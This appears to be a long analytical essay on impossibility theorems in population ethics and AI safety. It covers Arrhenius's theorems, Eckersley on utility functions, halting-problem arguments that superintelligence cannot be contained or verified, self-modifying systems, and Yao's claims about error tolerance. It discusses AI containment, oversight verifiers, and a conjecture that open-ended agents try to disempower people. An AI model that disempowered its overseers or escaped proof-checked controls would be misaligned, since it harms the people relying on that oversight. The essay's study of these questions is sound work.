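Average utilitarianism blocks the argument at the addition step, because A+ has a lower average than A. But it also implies that adding one dreadful life to A is better than adding a thousand very good ones, which is arguably a worse conclusion than the one it avoids. Adding 1,000 people at 80 lowers the average to 85, while adding one person at −90 lowers it only to 89.8.

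### Arrhenius's sixth theorem

Gustaf Arrhenius proved six theorems that replace Parfit's steps with weaker conditions. His favourite is the sixth, which Arrhenius (2011) presents in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*. No ranking of populations meets all five of these conditions:

- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everybody in one has the same welfare and is better off than anybody in the other, the equal population is better.
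- General non-extreme priority: for a person at any welfare level, there is some number of other people such that raising them all from barely good lives to excellent ones makes up for a slight loss to her.
- Non-elitism: if one person is better off than others, a slight loss to her is acceptable when it raises enough of the others to her new level.
- Weak non-sadism: there is some number of bad lives such that adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those bad ones.
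- Weak quality addition: there is some number of terrible lives such that, whoever else exists, adding enough excellent lives is at least as good as adding those terrible lives plus any number of barely good ones.

Arrhenius's own wording of the last condition allows the amount of suffering to depend on who else exists. Thomas, in *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, found that the proof needs the slightly stronger version given here, which fixes that amount in advance.

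The proof constructs five populations and ranks them in a circle. Levels 1, 2 and 3 are the three lowest levels at which life is worth living.

| | Population | Why it is at least as good as the next |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Many excellent lives and some terrible ones | Non-extreme priority |
| 2 | Fewer excellent lives and some at level 3 | Quality addition, with non-extreme priority |
| 3 | A huge number of lives at level 3 | Egalitarian dominance |
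| 4 | The same number of lives at levels 1 and 2 | Non-elitism |
| 5 | The excellent lives from population 1 and very many at level 1 | Non-sadism, which leads back to population 1 |

Population 3 is strictly better than population 4, so the circle is a contradiction. Several links depend on repetition. For example, the proof gets from population 1 to population 2 by raising the terrible lives to level 3 in many small steps. Under non-extreme priority, the gain at each step is no more important than keeping some additional group of lives excellent instead of barely good.

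We can avoid Arrow's impossibility result by using measures of welfare that are comparable between people. This doesn't help with Arrhenius's theorem, which already assumes that we can at least sometimes compare people's welfare. Arrhenius notes that the theorem would still hold if we had all the information about welfare we could wish for.

### What each escape costs

The simplest response is to accept the repugnant conclusion. *In Defence of Repugnance* (Huemer 2008) argues that the conclusion is true and that the intuition against it may come from several distorting influences. *Repugnant conclusions* (Spears and Budolfson 2021) quotes a more cautious joint statement from the same year, in which Zuber and 28 other economists and philosophers declared that a theory can be minimally adequate without avoiding the conclusion. Signatories did not have to agree that the conclusion is true.

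Accepting the repugnant conclusion resolves Parfit's paradox but not Arrhenius's sixth theorem, which relies on a weaker and more convincing condition. Total utilitarianism violates that condition too, because it ranks 1,000 people at −90 together with 200,000 people at 1 (a total of 110,000) above 1,000 people at 90 (a total of 90,000). Someone who accepts a vast population of lives barely worth living might still refuse to add a thousand terrible lives to get it.

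Others reject non-extreme priority. The philosopher Simon Knutsson, who thinks satisfactory theories already exist, doesn't share the view that happiness for some people can counterbalance suffering for others. If it can't, no number of excellent lives makes up for even a slight worsening of a life full of suffering. This position is coherent, but many people would find it extreme.

A less obvious way to avoid the impossibility results is to deny that welfare comes in small steps. Thornley's *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* illustrates the idea with a case from Roger Crisp. A soul can choose to live as the composer Joseph Haydn or as an oyster that feels mild, constant pleasure. Each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, yet many people feel that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

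We can represent this with two numbers for each life, one for higher goods such as love and autonomy, and one for lower goods such as pleasure. Lexical Totalism adds up each kind separately and ranks populations by their total of higher goods, using lower goods only to break ties. If a "slight" difference never involves higher goods, this theory meets all five conditions, which shows that they are consistent under that reading. The repeated steps in Arrhenius's proof can then no longer lead from an excellent life to a terrible one.

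Defenders of this view have to explain why losing a little love or autonomy is never a slight loss, even though both seem to come in degrees. Some suggest that an excellent life requires several goods together, so losing any one of them makes a large difference.

Thornley shows that the impossibility returns once outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a policy raises one person's risk of losing her autonomy by 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and gives slightly more pleasure to as many other people as we like. If a coin with that probability of landing heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below 10⁻⁷³. Surely enough pleasure for others would outweigh such a risk. If so, repeating the trade 10¹⁰⁰ times makes the loss certain, and transitivity then restores the original condition. Lexical Totalism avoids this only if no amount of pleasure can outweigh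 even that risk.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson similarly argue that the theorems still matter even though no real policy leads to a known population. They show that the theorems extend to uncertain outcomes given one further plausible condition. Uncertainty also creates new problems for average utilitarianism. If welfare has no upper limit, a theory that maximises the expected average would give up population A for a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a population at welfare level 100,000 and otherwise a vast population at level 1. The gamble's expected average is about 101, but it would almost certainly produce the vast population of poor lives.

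The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have questioned transitivity. Without it, all five of Arrhenius's conditions can hold, and the "better than" ranking then contains a cycle. But Arrhenius has restated the theorems in terms of what a person ought to choose, without using transitivity, and the result is a situation in which every available action is forbidden.

### Eckersley's case against utility functions

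In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) applies these theorems to machines. A utility function puts all outcomes in a single order, and Arrhenius's theorems show that any such order violates some strong moral intuition. Eckersley concludes that systems that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives, such as medical decision aids and autonomous weapons, should not have utility functions in the strict sense.

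Eckersley considers several ways to keep all the conditions. A system could learn its objective from human feedback, but if it learns a single order, that order still violates one of the conditions. The supervisors' comparisons may also form a cycle. A designer could instead trade total welfare against average welfare at a fixed rate, but a rate that seems sensible for today's population would let total welfare dominate if the population became much larger. Eckersley thinks that choosing a condition to give up would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which one to give up.

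One of his two alternatives is a partial order, which can leave two outcomes incomparable. He proves that leaving only one comparison in a circle open is never enough. Suppose a system accepts that A+ is at least as good as A and that Z is better than A+, where A+ now includes the extra million people. By transitivity, Z is better than A, so the system can leave that comparison open only if it also leaves at least one of the others open.

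Arrhenius's theorem doesn't assume that all populations are comparable. Its conditions require some populations to be at least as good as others, and a system that treats them as incomparable fails to meet those conditions. Eckersley counts this as "uncertain satisfaction", which in effect weakens "at least as good as" to "not worse than". Eckersley therefore avoids the impossibility by weakening the moral conditions, since partial orders alone are not enough.

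A system with a partial order also has to do something when its options are incomparable. Eckersley suggests it could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but admits that none of these is ideal. Waiting also has an outcome of its own, and the person asked may have the same conflicting intuitions.

His other alternative is an uncertain order, which gives a probability that one outcome is better than another. Suppose n moral judgments form a circle, and let pᵢ be the probability that the correct order violates judgment i. Every order violates at least one of them, so

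$$p_1+p_2+\dots+p_n\ge 1$$

and at least one of the probabilities must be 1/n or more. Eckersley derives the same bound by a longer route.

With A, A+ and Z, a system can reach this limit by giving a probability of one-third to each of three orders:

- Z, A+, A
- A, Z, A+
- A+, A, Z

Each order violates a different one of the three judgments, so each judgment has a two-thirds chance of being right. But if the system follows the more probable judgment for each pair, it prefers A+ to A, Z to A+, and A to Z. This is the cycle that Ann, Ben and Cara produced under majority voting, with three moral theories in place of three voters.

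Uncertainty therefore spreads the conflict across the judgments without removing it. The twelve-round version of Parfit's argument has 24 steps and a final comparison with A, so each of the 25 judgments could have as little as a 4 per cent chance of being wrong, but at least one is certain to be wrong. The judgments rest on only three principles, about adding people, sharing welfare equally and avoiding the repugnant conclusion. However many steps there are, at least one of those principles has at least a one-third chance of failing somewhere.

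An uncertain system that assigns a utility function to each possible order and maximises their weighted average is still maximising a single utility function, so the theorems apply to it in full. Eckersley proposes other rules, such as choosing the option most likely to be best if it is ahead by a large enough margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. With the three orders above, each population is equally likely to be best, so the system would always ask for supervision.

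Asking may be valuable for other reasons. Eckersley conjectures that powerful agents whose objectives are open-ended and free of uncertainty will nearly always try to disempower others, while uncertain agents will do so only in response to a broad threat. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the impossibility theorems don't imply them. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Eckersley and Arrhenius when discussing whether people can control AI, but the theorems fail the relevance step of the counterfactual test there. Even if a perfect ranking of populations existed, developers would still have to make a system adopt it and be able to correct the system if it didn't.

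### Repugnant conclusions for nearly every theory

Spears and Budolfson argue that giving up another condition doesn't avoid the repugnant conclusion, although the theorems seem to offer that choice. The usual definition of the conclusion compares two populations and assumes that nobody else exists, but any real decision leaves some people unaffected, including everyone who has already died.

In one of their examples, ten people have welfare of −10 whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at 9 and adding 10,000 people at 0.000001, whose lives are barely worth living. Average welfare is −0.5 if the ten are added and about −0.01 if the 10,000 are added. Average utilitarianism therefore favours adding the 10,000, while total utilitarianism favours adding the ten.

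Their main theorem generalises this to theories that make some modest assumptions about good and bad lives and on which the fate of a small group matters less and less to the overall evaluation as the rest of the population grows. With suitable bystanders, all these theories can rank a vast number of barely good lives, together with many terrible ones, above any given number of excellent lives. The theorem applies to total and average utilitarianism, and to compromises that are close to the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones. In *Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (2021), Spears and Stefánsson find that two such compromises become nearly identical to the total view under plausible assumptions about the size and welfare of the world's population over time.

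Some theories escape the main theorem, including maximin, which looks only at the worst-off person. To cover them, Spears and Budolfson widen the definition again to let the tiny benefits go to existing people as well as new ones. They conclude that avoiding repugnance cannot help us choose between theories, because every plausible theory has some repugnant implication. That conclusion depends on their claim that the new cases are as bad as Parfit's. The claim is plausible when the only change is to add unaffected bystanders. It is less convincing for the widest definition, because someone might object to creating a vast population of poor lives but not to giving small benefits to existing people.

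If they are right, a designer who gives up mere addition to avoid the repugnant conclusion may lose a plausible principle and still get another form of the conclusion. A theorem's list of conditions is then a poor guide to the designer's options, because slightly rewording a condition that some theories meet can produce one that no theory meets.

The dispute is also harder to settle than one about a technical assumption. An engineer can check whether a program has the memory limit that a theorem assumes, and a pollster can check whether voters' preferences are single-peaked, but no test of a system will show that non-elitism is false. Finding a theory that meets all the other conditions doesn't settle the dispute either. Simple arithmetic shows that total utilitarianism meets every condition in Arrhenius's sixth theorem except weak quality addition, yet people still disagree about whether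 anyone should follow that theory. Even the seemingly factual assumption that welfare comes in small steps depends on what makes a life good.

Designers may not need to settle the whole dispute before a system can act. Spears and Budolfson point out that rival theories often give the same policy advice, and that analysts can check whether a recommendation holds under different theories. A system could act when a wide range of theories agree and refer other decisions to people. Theories probably agree more often about a hospital budget than about a plan that could multiply the number of future people by a million.

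## The proof that no program can verify the safety of every program

Even if people agreed on what an AI system should do, an overseer would still have to check that it does. Ideally she would have a verifier, a procedure that takes a system and reports whether it has a stated safety property. Theorems from the 1930s and 1950s show that no verifier can be right about every program. Some writers conclude from this that nobody can prove an advanced AI system safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, a 2026 article in *PNAS Nexus*, uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that sufficiently powerful models will behave unpredictably.

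### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, while one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will halt. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a week might halt later or run forever.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. Suppose a program H could always determine correctly whether a program P halts on input x. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program P and uses H to determine whether P halts when given its own text as input. If H returns "halts", D loops forever. If H returns "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever H returns, so H cannot exist.

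In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result by proving that no program can determine, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial semantic property. A property is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Being shorter than 100 lines is non-trivial but not semantic, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply to it, and it can be checked by counting lines.

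### A verifier for harm

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. Their paper appeared in the peer-reviewed *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, after a preprint of 2016. They imagine a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running program R on input D harms humans and "false" otherwise. A controller would use it to block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. They prove that no such function is computable:

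1. Take any program T and any input I. T runs in isolation, so it cannot hurt anybody.
2. Write a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I and then, if T finishes, does something that harms people.
3. HaltHarm harms people exactly when T halts on I.
4. Harm could therefore tell us whether T halts on I, by telling us whether HaltHarm is harmful. This would work for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

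The proof starts by assuming that Harm works "for every possible program R and input D", and everything depends on that phrase. The theorem denies that a single verifier V is right in all cases:

$$\neg\exists V\;\forall R\;\forall D:\; V(R,D)=\mathrm{Harm}(R,D)$$

The proof still allows a correct verifier for each individual case. For one fixed program and input, either a verifier that always answers "harmful" or one that always answers "harmless" is correct, although we may not know which. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), a short reply from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, makes a similar point. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

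Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this objection by assuming that a superintelligent system must be able to simulate any program, and that its input, the state of the world, may contain any program. Fixing R then doesn't help, because D can still contain any program. A Python interpreter, for example, is one fixed program, but no verifier can determine for every Python script whether running it will do damage.

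However, a system that runs whatever it receives is easy to judge. It is unsafe because somebody can give it a harmful script, so a verifier can reject it. The undecidable question is which scripts to let it run. CSER also point out that developers could build an AI that doesn't execute arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program too, but she has reasons for choosing which ones to carry out.

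### Letting the verifier answer "unknown"

The controller in the theorem has to allow every harmless run. Suppose we drop that condition and let the verifier answer "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown", as long as its "safe" and "unsafe" answers are always correct. The overseer refuses to deploy any system that gets "unknown".

A verifier that always answers "unknown" meets these conditions but is useless. A better one looks for patterns. For example, a program might set a counter to 0, keep adding 2, and sound an alarm if the counter ever equals 7. Running the program, for however long, can't prove that the alarm will never sound. But the counter starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and 7 is odd. A verifier that finds this pattern can answer "safe". If it finds no such pattern within an hour, it answers "unknown".

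The time limit also answers an objection from Iyad Rahwan, one of Alfonseca's co-authors. In ProcessOnline's *Super-intelligent AI would be uncontrollable*, he says a containment program would be "unusable" because an overseer would not know whether it was still analysing the threat or had finished. With a time limit, the overseer always gets an answer.

Mathematicians have used verifiers of this kind on the busy beaver problem, which Alfonseca and colleagues chose to illustrate how hard containment would be. The problem asks how long a Turing machine with n states can run on a blank tape before it halts. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and its number of states measures the size of its program. In 2021 the answer was known only for n below 5, and about 40 five-state machines remained unresolved.

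*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025 preprint) proves that the answer for five states is 47,176,870 steps. The proof had to establish whether each of 181,385,789 machines halts. It uses "deciders", which *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) defines as programs that answer HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. Most of the deciders in the proof work like the argument about the even counter. They look for a set of situations that includes the starting point, that the machine can never leave, and in which it never halts. No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so these needed individual proofs. One of them runs for more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps before it settles into a loop. Coq, a program that checks formal proofs, confirmed the whole argument.

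Even a verifier that is allowed to answer "unknown" must give that answer for infinitely many safe programs if it always finishes and never makes a mistake. If there were only finitely many, a programmer could list them in a table, and every other program that got "unknown" would be unsafe. The verifier and the table together would then classify every program correctly, which contradicts Rice's theorem. For some programs, the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove whether they halt. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 748-state Turing machine that halts only if those axioms contradict each other. If the axioms are consistent, the machine runs forever, but nobody can prove this from the axioms.

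Researchers built that machine on purpose, and CSER argue that it takes deliberate effort to write a program that is unpredictable in principle. The busy beaver project makes this less reassuring, because a search through all small programs turned up the 13 stubborn machines without anyone designing them. Some six-state machines already seem to pose hard, unsolved mathematical problems. Developers also find neural networks by a kind of search, rather than writing them line by line, so an overseer may get "unknown" very often.

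Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that in the best case an overseer must accept a small, positive error rate. Their theorem doesn't imply this, because a verifier that may answer "unknown" need not make any errors. Answering "unknown" would make the verifier less useful but no less safe.

### Restricting the class of programs

Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and propose building only systems that always halt (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, *Scientific Reports*, 2025). An ordinary neural network always halts because it performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as addition and multiplication. If its input has L bits, a verifier can run it on all 2ᴸ possible inputs and use a judge function to check whether each output is acceptable for its input. A boiler controller that reads ten on/off sensors would need 1,024 checks.

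Guaranteed halting isn't enough to make a program's other properties decidable, though Melo and colleagues suggest it is. For any program T, we can write a new program that receives a number n, runs T for n steps, and prints "bad" if T has finished by then and "good" if it hasn't. The new program halts for every n, but it prints "bad" for some n exactly when T halts. So no verifier can decide, for every program of this form, whether it ever prints "bad". The guarantee has to be combined with a limit on the length of the input, which Melo and colleagues take for granted in their calculation with 2ᴸ.

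An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly, so it may run forever even if each call halts. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces it to stop. A forced stop isn't strictly necessary for a verifier to succeed if memory is limited, as it is in every real computer. A computer with m bits of memory can be in at most 2ᵐ states, so if it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must have repeated a state and will never halt.

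Alfonseca's paper dismisses restricted classes of programs because a superintelligent system would use a general-purpose programming language and take the state of the world as its input. But the program with the even counter could be written in such a language and still be proved safe. And a machine receives information about the world only through sensors, which deliver a finite number of bits each second.

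Melo and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't require inspecting the model. The judge function examines each output as the model produces it and replaces any that it rejects with a harmless default. The combined system never gives an output that the judge rejects, whatever model is inside. This works for any model that halts, provided somebody can write the judge function so that it also halts.

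### Building the system together with its proof

A developer can also give the verifier more information. For the counter program, she supplies the claim that the counter is always even. The verifier then only has to check that 0 is even, that adding 2 to an even number gives an even number, and that 7 is odd, rather than discover the pattern itself. This verifier always finishes because checking a proof is mechanical, whereas searching for one may never end. It rejects any program submitted without a valid proof.

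A verifier that accepts only programs with a safety proof is consistent with Rice's theorem, because it doesn't sort all programs into safe and unsafe. Engineers already work this way. CSER notes that specialists write code in a form that suits verification, and that they have proved an operating system was implemented correctly. Melo and colleagues propose assembling AI systems from components with proofs, using only operations that preserve the safety property. However, the overseer has to give up every safe program that nobody can prove safe.

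### Trakhtenbrot's theorem and finite machines

In a June 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita argues that these escapes only move the obstruction elsewhere. His reply to the proposal for finite, halting machines relies on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950.

A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations between them. For example, the objects could be moments and memory cells, and a relation could specify which cells contain a 1 at which moments. A logical sentence such as "some cell always contains a 1" is true in some structures and false in others. Trakhtenbrot's theorem states that no algorithm can list exactly the sentences that are true in every finite structure.

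The proof starts with any Turing machine M and a sentence φ that describes a complete run of M, from its first step until it halts. If M halts, φ is true in some finite structure, namely a record of that run. If M never halts, no such record exists, so "not φ" is true in every finite structure. An algorithm that listed exactly the sentences true in every finite structure would therefore eventually list "not φ" if and only if M never halts. We could then solve the halting problem by running M and the algorithm side by side until either M halted or "not φ" was listed.

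Gumbau Mezquita concedes that a verifier can check any one fixed finite structure by exhaustive search. In principle, that is most of what an overseer needs, since she wants to know about one system on particular hardware. If the system might expand, she can limit its size, which leaves only finitely many structures to search. He replies that the guarantee must cover whatever configuration the system turns itself into next, but this makes the problem undecidable only if there is no limit on the system's growth. Even without a limit, one proof can cover every size, as with the proof that the counter's value is always an even number, which holds however much memory the computer has.

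### Systems that modify themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's second theorem concerns a system that rewrites its own program. Let Φ be the rule that turns each program x into its next version, Φ(x). He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can determine for every x whether Φ(x) has the same safety status as x (both safe or both unsafe). The proof applies Rice's theorem to this property.

The conditions are odd for a theorem about AI safety. The next version's behaviour must depend only on what the current program does, not on its code, even though a system that edits itself works on its code. A program that never outputs anything must count as unsafe, and Φ must turn at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

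From this theorem he infers that no algorithm can tell whether a system already known to be safe will remain safe after its next change. The inference fails in his own example. There, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input, and Φ removes its outputs for every input except 0. The next version is therefore never safe, so a verifier that always answers "no" is correct. Only the original program's safety is undecidable.

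Other rules do produce the result he wants. Suppose the current version names a program T that the next version must run to the end before it answers anything. Even if we know that the current version answers every input, the next one will do so only if T halts. An overseer who lets a system change itself without restriction therefore cannot always predict whether it will stay safe.

She can instead permit only modifications that come with a proof. Suppose a heating controller rewrites its own schedule every week, and its last instruction caps the water temperature at 60°C. A separate checker installs a new version only if a valid proof shows that nothing in it can bypass the cap. The checker doesn't have to predict what the controller will propose, because it can reject any version that lacks such a proof. If the first version is safe, every later version is safe too, even if the controller's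 behaviour keeps changing forever. The controller is therefore a counterexample to Gumbau Mezquita's claim that lasting certification is available only for systems whose behaviour has stopped changing.

He admits that his theorem doesn't apply if the overseer restricts the permitted modifications, but says that this reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. The system can't make safe improvements that lack a proof, and it has to wait for the checker to certify each new version before that version can act.

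A system that tries to improve the checker faces a further limit. *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, an archived manuscript by Haider, discusses an AI that acts only when it can prove that the consequences are good and that is trying to build a more powerful successor. If the successor will also act on proofs, the first AI would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem, which is related to Gödel's, prevents this when both use the same axioms. It shows that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable in this system, then S is true", it can also prove S. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

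Haider concludes that no containment mechanism can be foolproof, but Löb's theorem doesn't rule out the heating controller. Its checker examines each new version directly and never has to rely on a proof that a later version might produce. But the system cannot adopt stronger axioms or a new checker by itself. People have to approve such changes, and no theorem guarantees that they will judge correctly.

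Gumbau Mezquita also argues that verification leads to an endless chain of verifiers, because a verifier able to audit a general AI would have to be a general AI itself and would need its own verifier. His theorem assumes that every verifier in the chain modifies itself. A proof checker doesn't have to modify itself, and it can be much simpler than the system that found the proof. (His separate argument that weaker supervisors miss violations concerns supervisors that see only a limited sample of a system's behaviour.) The chain can stop at a small, fixed program that many people have inspected. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that their readers have to trust such a program, Coq. It could contain a bug, but that is an ordinary engineering risk.

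### Cost and specification

For the relevance step of the counterfactual test, suppose that Turing was wrong and some program solves the halting problem. It would always finish, but it might take longer than the age of the universe. Verifiers for large finite systems already have this problem. Perfect play in chess is computable because the number of positions is finite, but there are about 10⁴⁴ of them, too many to check. If a language model accepts prompts of 1,000 words or word fragments from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts. Melo and colleagues therefore want designs that leave around 2⁸⁰ cases to check, rather than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a memory with a million bits.

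Gumbau Mezquita proves that checking a fixed finite system can be PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. He says some cases would then need exponential time if P ≠ PSPACE, a standard conjecture, but the conjecture only rules out polynomial time. His result is also about the worst case. A system with a simple structure can be quick to check however many states it has, as the counter shows.

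Verifiers for neural networks try to exploit such structure. Many networks are linear within each of a large number of regions of their input space, so a verifier can check each region instead of every input. Melo and colleagues cite a 2023 method that lists these regions. Another approach passes ranges of values through the network. If x lies between 0 and 1, a unit that computes 2x + 1 gives a result between 1 and 3. But the ranges can be too wide. If two units each output x and a third subtracts one from the other, the true result is always 0, but the ranges allow anything from −1 to 1. The verifier may then have to return "unknown" for a safe network.

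These methods suit properties that an engineer can state in numbers, such as that a controller's output stays within limits or that a slight change to an image doesn't alter its label. The general conduct of a chatbot is hard to state this way. In their 2025 paper, Melo and colleagues name RLHF and trained filters that block harmful outputs as the nearest practical counterparts to their judge function, and note that neither comes with a proof. They leave applying their own approach to language models for future work. Gumbau Mezquita likewise describes industry practice in 2026 as closest to repeated statistical testing, without exact guarantees.

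Defining the safety property would remain a problem even with unlimited computing power and a solution to the halting problem. Alfonseca's proof assumes a procedure that harms humans and a precise definition of harm. Melo and colleagues regard the judge function as the main practical difficulty. Suppose a chatbot explains which cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The answer protects one reader and helps another hurt somebody, so no function of the question and answer alone can determine whether it does harm.

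### Whether only the worst case matters

In *On Controllability of AI*, a 2020 preprint that later became a workshop paper, Yampolskiy argues that researchers should study the hardest case. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that plays tic-tac-toe, but he thinks advances in technology mean we will eventually have to deal with a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and that we may get only one attempt. A method that worked in that case would also work in easier ones. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when humanity's survival is at stake.

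High stakes are a good reason to demand a worst-case guarantee, one that holds for every possible input or system. The overseer needs a guarantee for every input to the system she deploys, whereas Rice's theorem concerns every system anybody could write. Similarly, an engineer who builds a bridge over a deep gorge has to plan for the worst storm, but she doesn't need a method that can assess every possible arrangement of steel. In both cases, high stakes are a reason to choose a design that can be analysed.

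Yampolskiy himself quotes a warning from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that calling safe AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single safe design would refute it. Nobody has produced a safe design for a superintelligent system. The theorems don't show that such a design is impossible, but the heating controller and the five-state machines are far too simple to show that one exists.

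Yampolskiy's argument is more convincing as a prediction about what people will build. Developers compete on capability, and the most capable systems may be ones nobody can prove safe. A rule against deploying any system without a safety proof would not require a universal verifier, but every developer would have to follow it, and today it would rule out deploying any large language model.

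## Whether tolerating a small failure rate removes the barrier

An overseer who cannot get a safety proof might accept a system that fails once in a million uses, just as Ann and Ben might accept a difference of one coin. But tolerating a small failure rate doesn't always help. The quantitative voting theorems show that cycles cannot become arbitrarily rare under a rule that keeps independence and spreads influence widely. Two papers from 2025 claim that tolerating errors doesn't help with AI safety either.

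### The inheritance theorem

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, gives five arguments that perfectly safe AI is impossible, then a theorem meant to extend such results to systems with small errors. Let θ stand for a system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Let L(θ) be its safety loss, which is zero for a perfectly safe system and could be, for example, the share of inputs on which it acts unsafely. For a tolerance ε, the safe set is

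$$S_\varepsilon=\{\theta : L(\theta)\le\varepsilon\}$$

Suppose somebody has proved that S₀, the set of perfectly safe systems, has zero volume, in the way that a line drawn on a page has zero area. The "ε-Bound Inheritance Theorem" states that S_ε then has zero volume for every ε above zero, under four conditions:

- The original argument uses only properties of the parameters, and never the special value ε = 0.
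- Every set and function in the argument is measurable, so that volumes make sense.
- The loss changes continuously as the parameters change.
- The original theorem concludes that almost every choice of parameters is unsafe.

The proof uses a stricter tolerance δ, smaller than ε, for which S_δ has zero volume, and relies on S_ε lying inside S_δ. This inclusion is backwards. Every system that fails at most once in a million uses also fails at most once in a thousand, so the stricter set lies inside the looser one, which could still have positive volume. The proof also takes δ from a "Lemma A.3", but the paper has only an Axiom A.3, which concerns something else.

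Nobody can repair the proof, because the conclusion is false. If the loss is the share of unsafe inputs, a tolerance of 1 admits every system, so the theorem would imply that the set of all systems has zero volume. The theorem could be true only if no impossibility result met its conditions, in which case it would not extend any of those results.

The continuity condition supports the opposite conclusion. If one system is perfectly safe, systems with nearly the same parameters have nearly zero loss, and they fill a region with positive volume. For example, suppose a thermostat has one dial that turns from 0 to 1, and its loss is the dial's distance from 0.5. Only one setting is perfect, but 2 per cent of settings have a loss of at most 0.01, so tolerating that small error removes the barrier.

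Yao's own simulation supports the same conclusion. Of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies, 186 (0.372 per cent) had a hazard probability below 0.01. A developer who tried a few hundred at random would probably find one, although Yao presents the result as evidence that such policies are extremely rare.

Even a valid version of the theorem would cover only results about the volume of the safe set. Yao treats the difficulty of verification separately, in a proof that takes a logical formula with m true-or-false variables and builds a system that acts safely on exactly those inputs that make the formula true. The system is perfectly safe if and only if the formula is always true, and nobody knows a fast way to check that for every formula. If the formula is false in one case, the system fails on one of its 2ᵐ inputs, so the proof works for any tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ.

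But a tolerance below 2⁻ᵐ doesn't allow even one of the 2ᵐ possible inputs to be unsafe, so it is the same as requiring perfect safety. Yao claims that a tolerance of one in a billion falls within the hard range for any sufficiently complex system, but this proof covers that tolerance only for systems with fewer than 30 input bits. As inputs get larger, the proof covers only smaller and smaller tolerances. With 1,000 input bits, they must be below about 10⁻³⁰¹, which is far stricter than an engineer would ask for.

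### Sensitivity to small changes

Three months later, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (Yao, 2025) used a different kind of tolerance. A universal approximator is a family of functions that can approximate any continuous function as closely as we like, and neural networks of unlimited size are the standard example. Yao argues that any useful universal approximator must be full of "catastrophes", inputs at which a tiny change produces a large change in behaviour.

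The paper never formally defines "(ε, δ)-safe". Its discussion of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network badly wrong, suggests that a network is safe at an input if no change smaller than δ alters the output by more than ε. This would limit how sensitive the network is to small changes, not how often it fails. Changing one digit can greatly change a calculator's answer without making the calculator dangerous, and a medical system that recommends the same fatal dose to everybody would count as safe under this definition.

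For a network with C parameters and d input dimensions, the main bound on the share of safe inputs is

$$\mu(\text{safe inputs})\le K\,e^{-\alpha C/\delta^{d}}$$

where K and α are constants. This cannot be right as it stands. The tolerance ε doesn't appear on the right-hand side. If a network's outputs always lie between 0 and 1 and we tolerate a change of 2, every input is safe, yet the bound implies that a large network has almost no safe inputs. The bound also gets smaller as δ shrinks, although a smaller δ means there are fewer changes to worry about.

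In a worked example, Yao calculates that a safe network could have at most 0.000028 parameters, and infers that no non-trivial network can be safe. But a network with one parameter that outputs the parameter's value for every input exceeds this limit and is perfectly insensitive to its input, so the bound is false.

One problem is that Yao counts every boundary between a network's linear regions as a catastrophe. A common type of unit outputs x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope changes suddenly at 0, but its output doesn't jump, since changing x by 0.001 changes the output by at most 0.001.

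Adversarial examples are a good reason to worry about attackers, but finding them in existing networks doesn't prove that every possible network has them. Yao also concedes that a random input is unlikely to trigger a catastrophe in practice, and that training favours stable regions. For a system whose users aren't trying to break it, that is most of what an overseer means by a low failure rate.

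### Rare functions and trained ones

*The Alignment Trap* also argues by counting functions. With m input bits and one output bit, there are 2^(2ᵐ) possible functions. If only one is safe, the safe share for ten input bits is about 1 in 10³⁰⁸.

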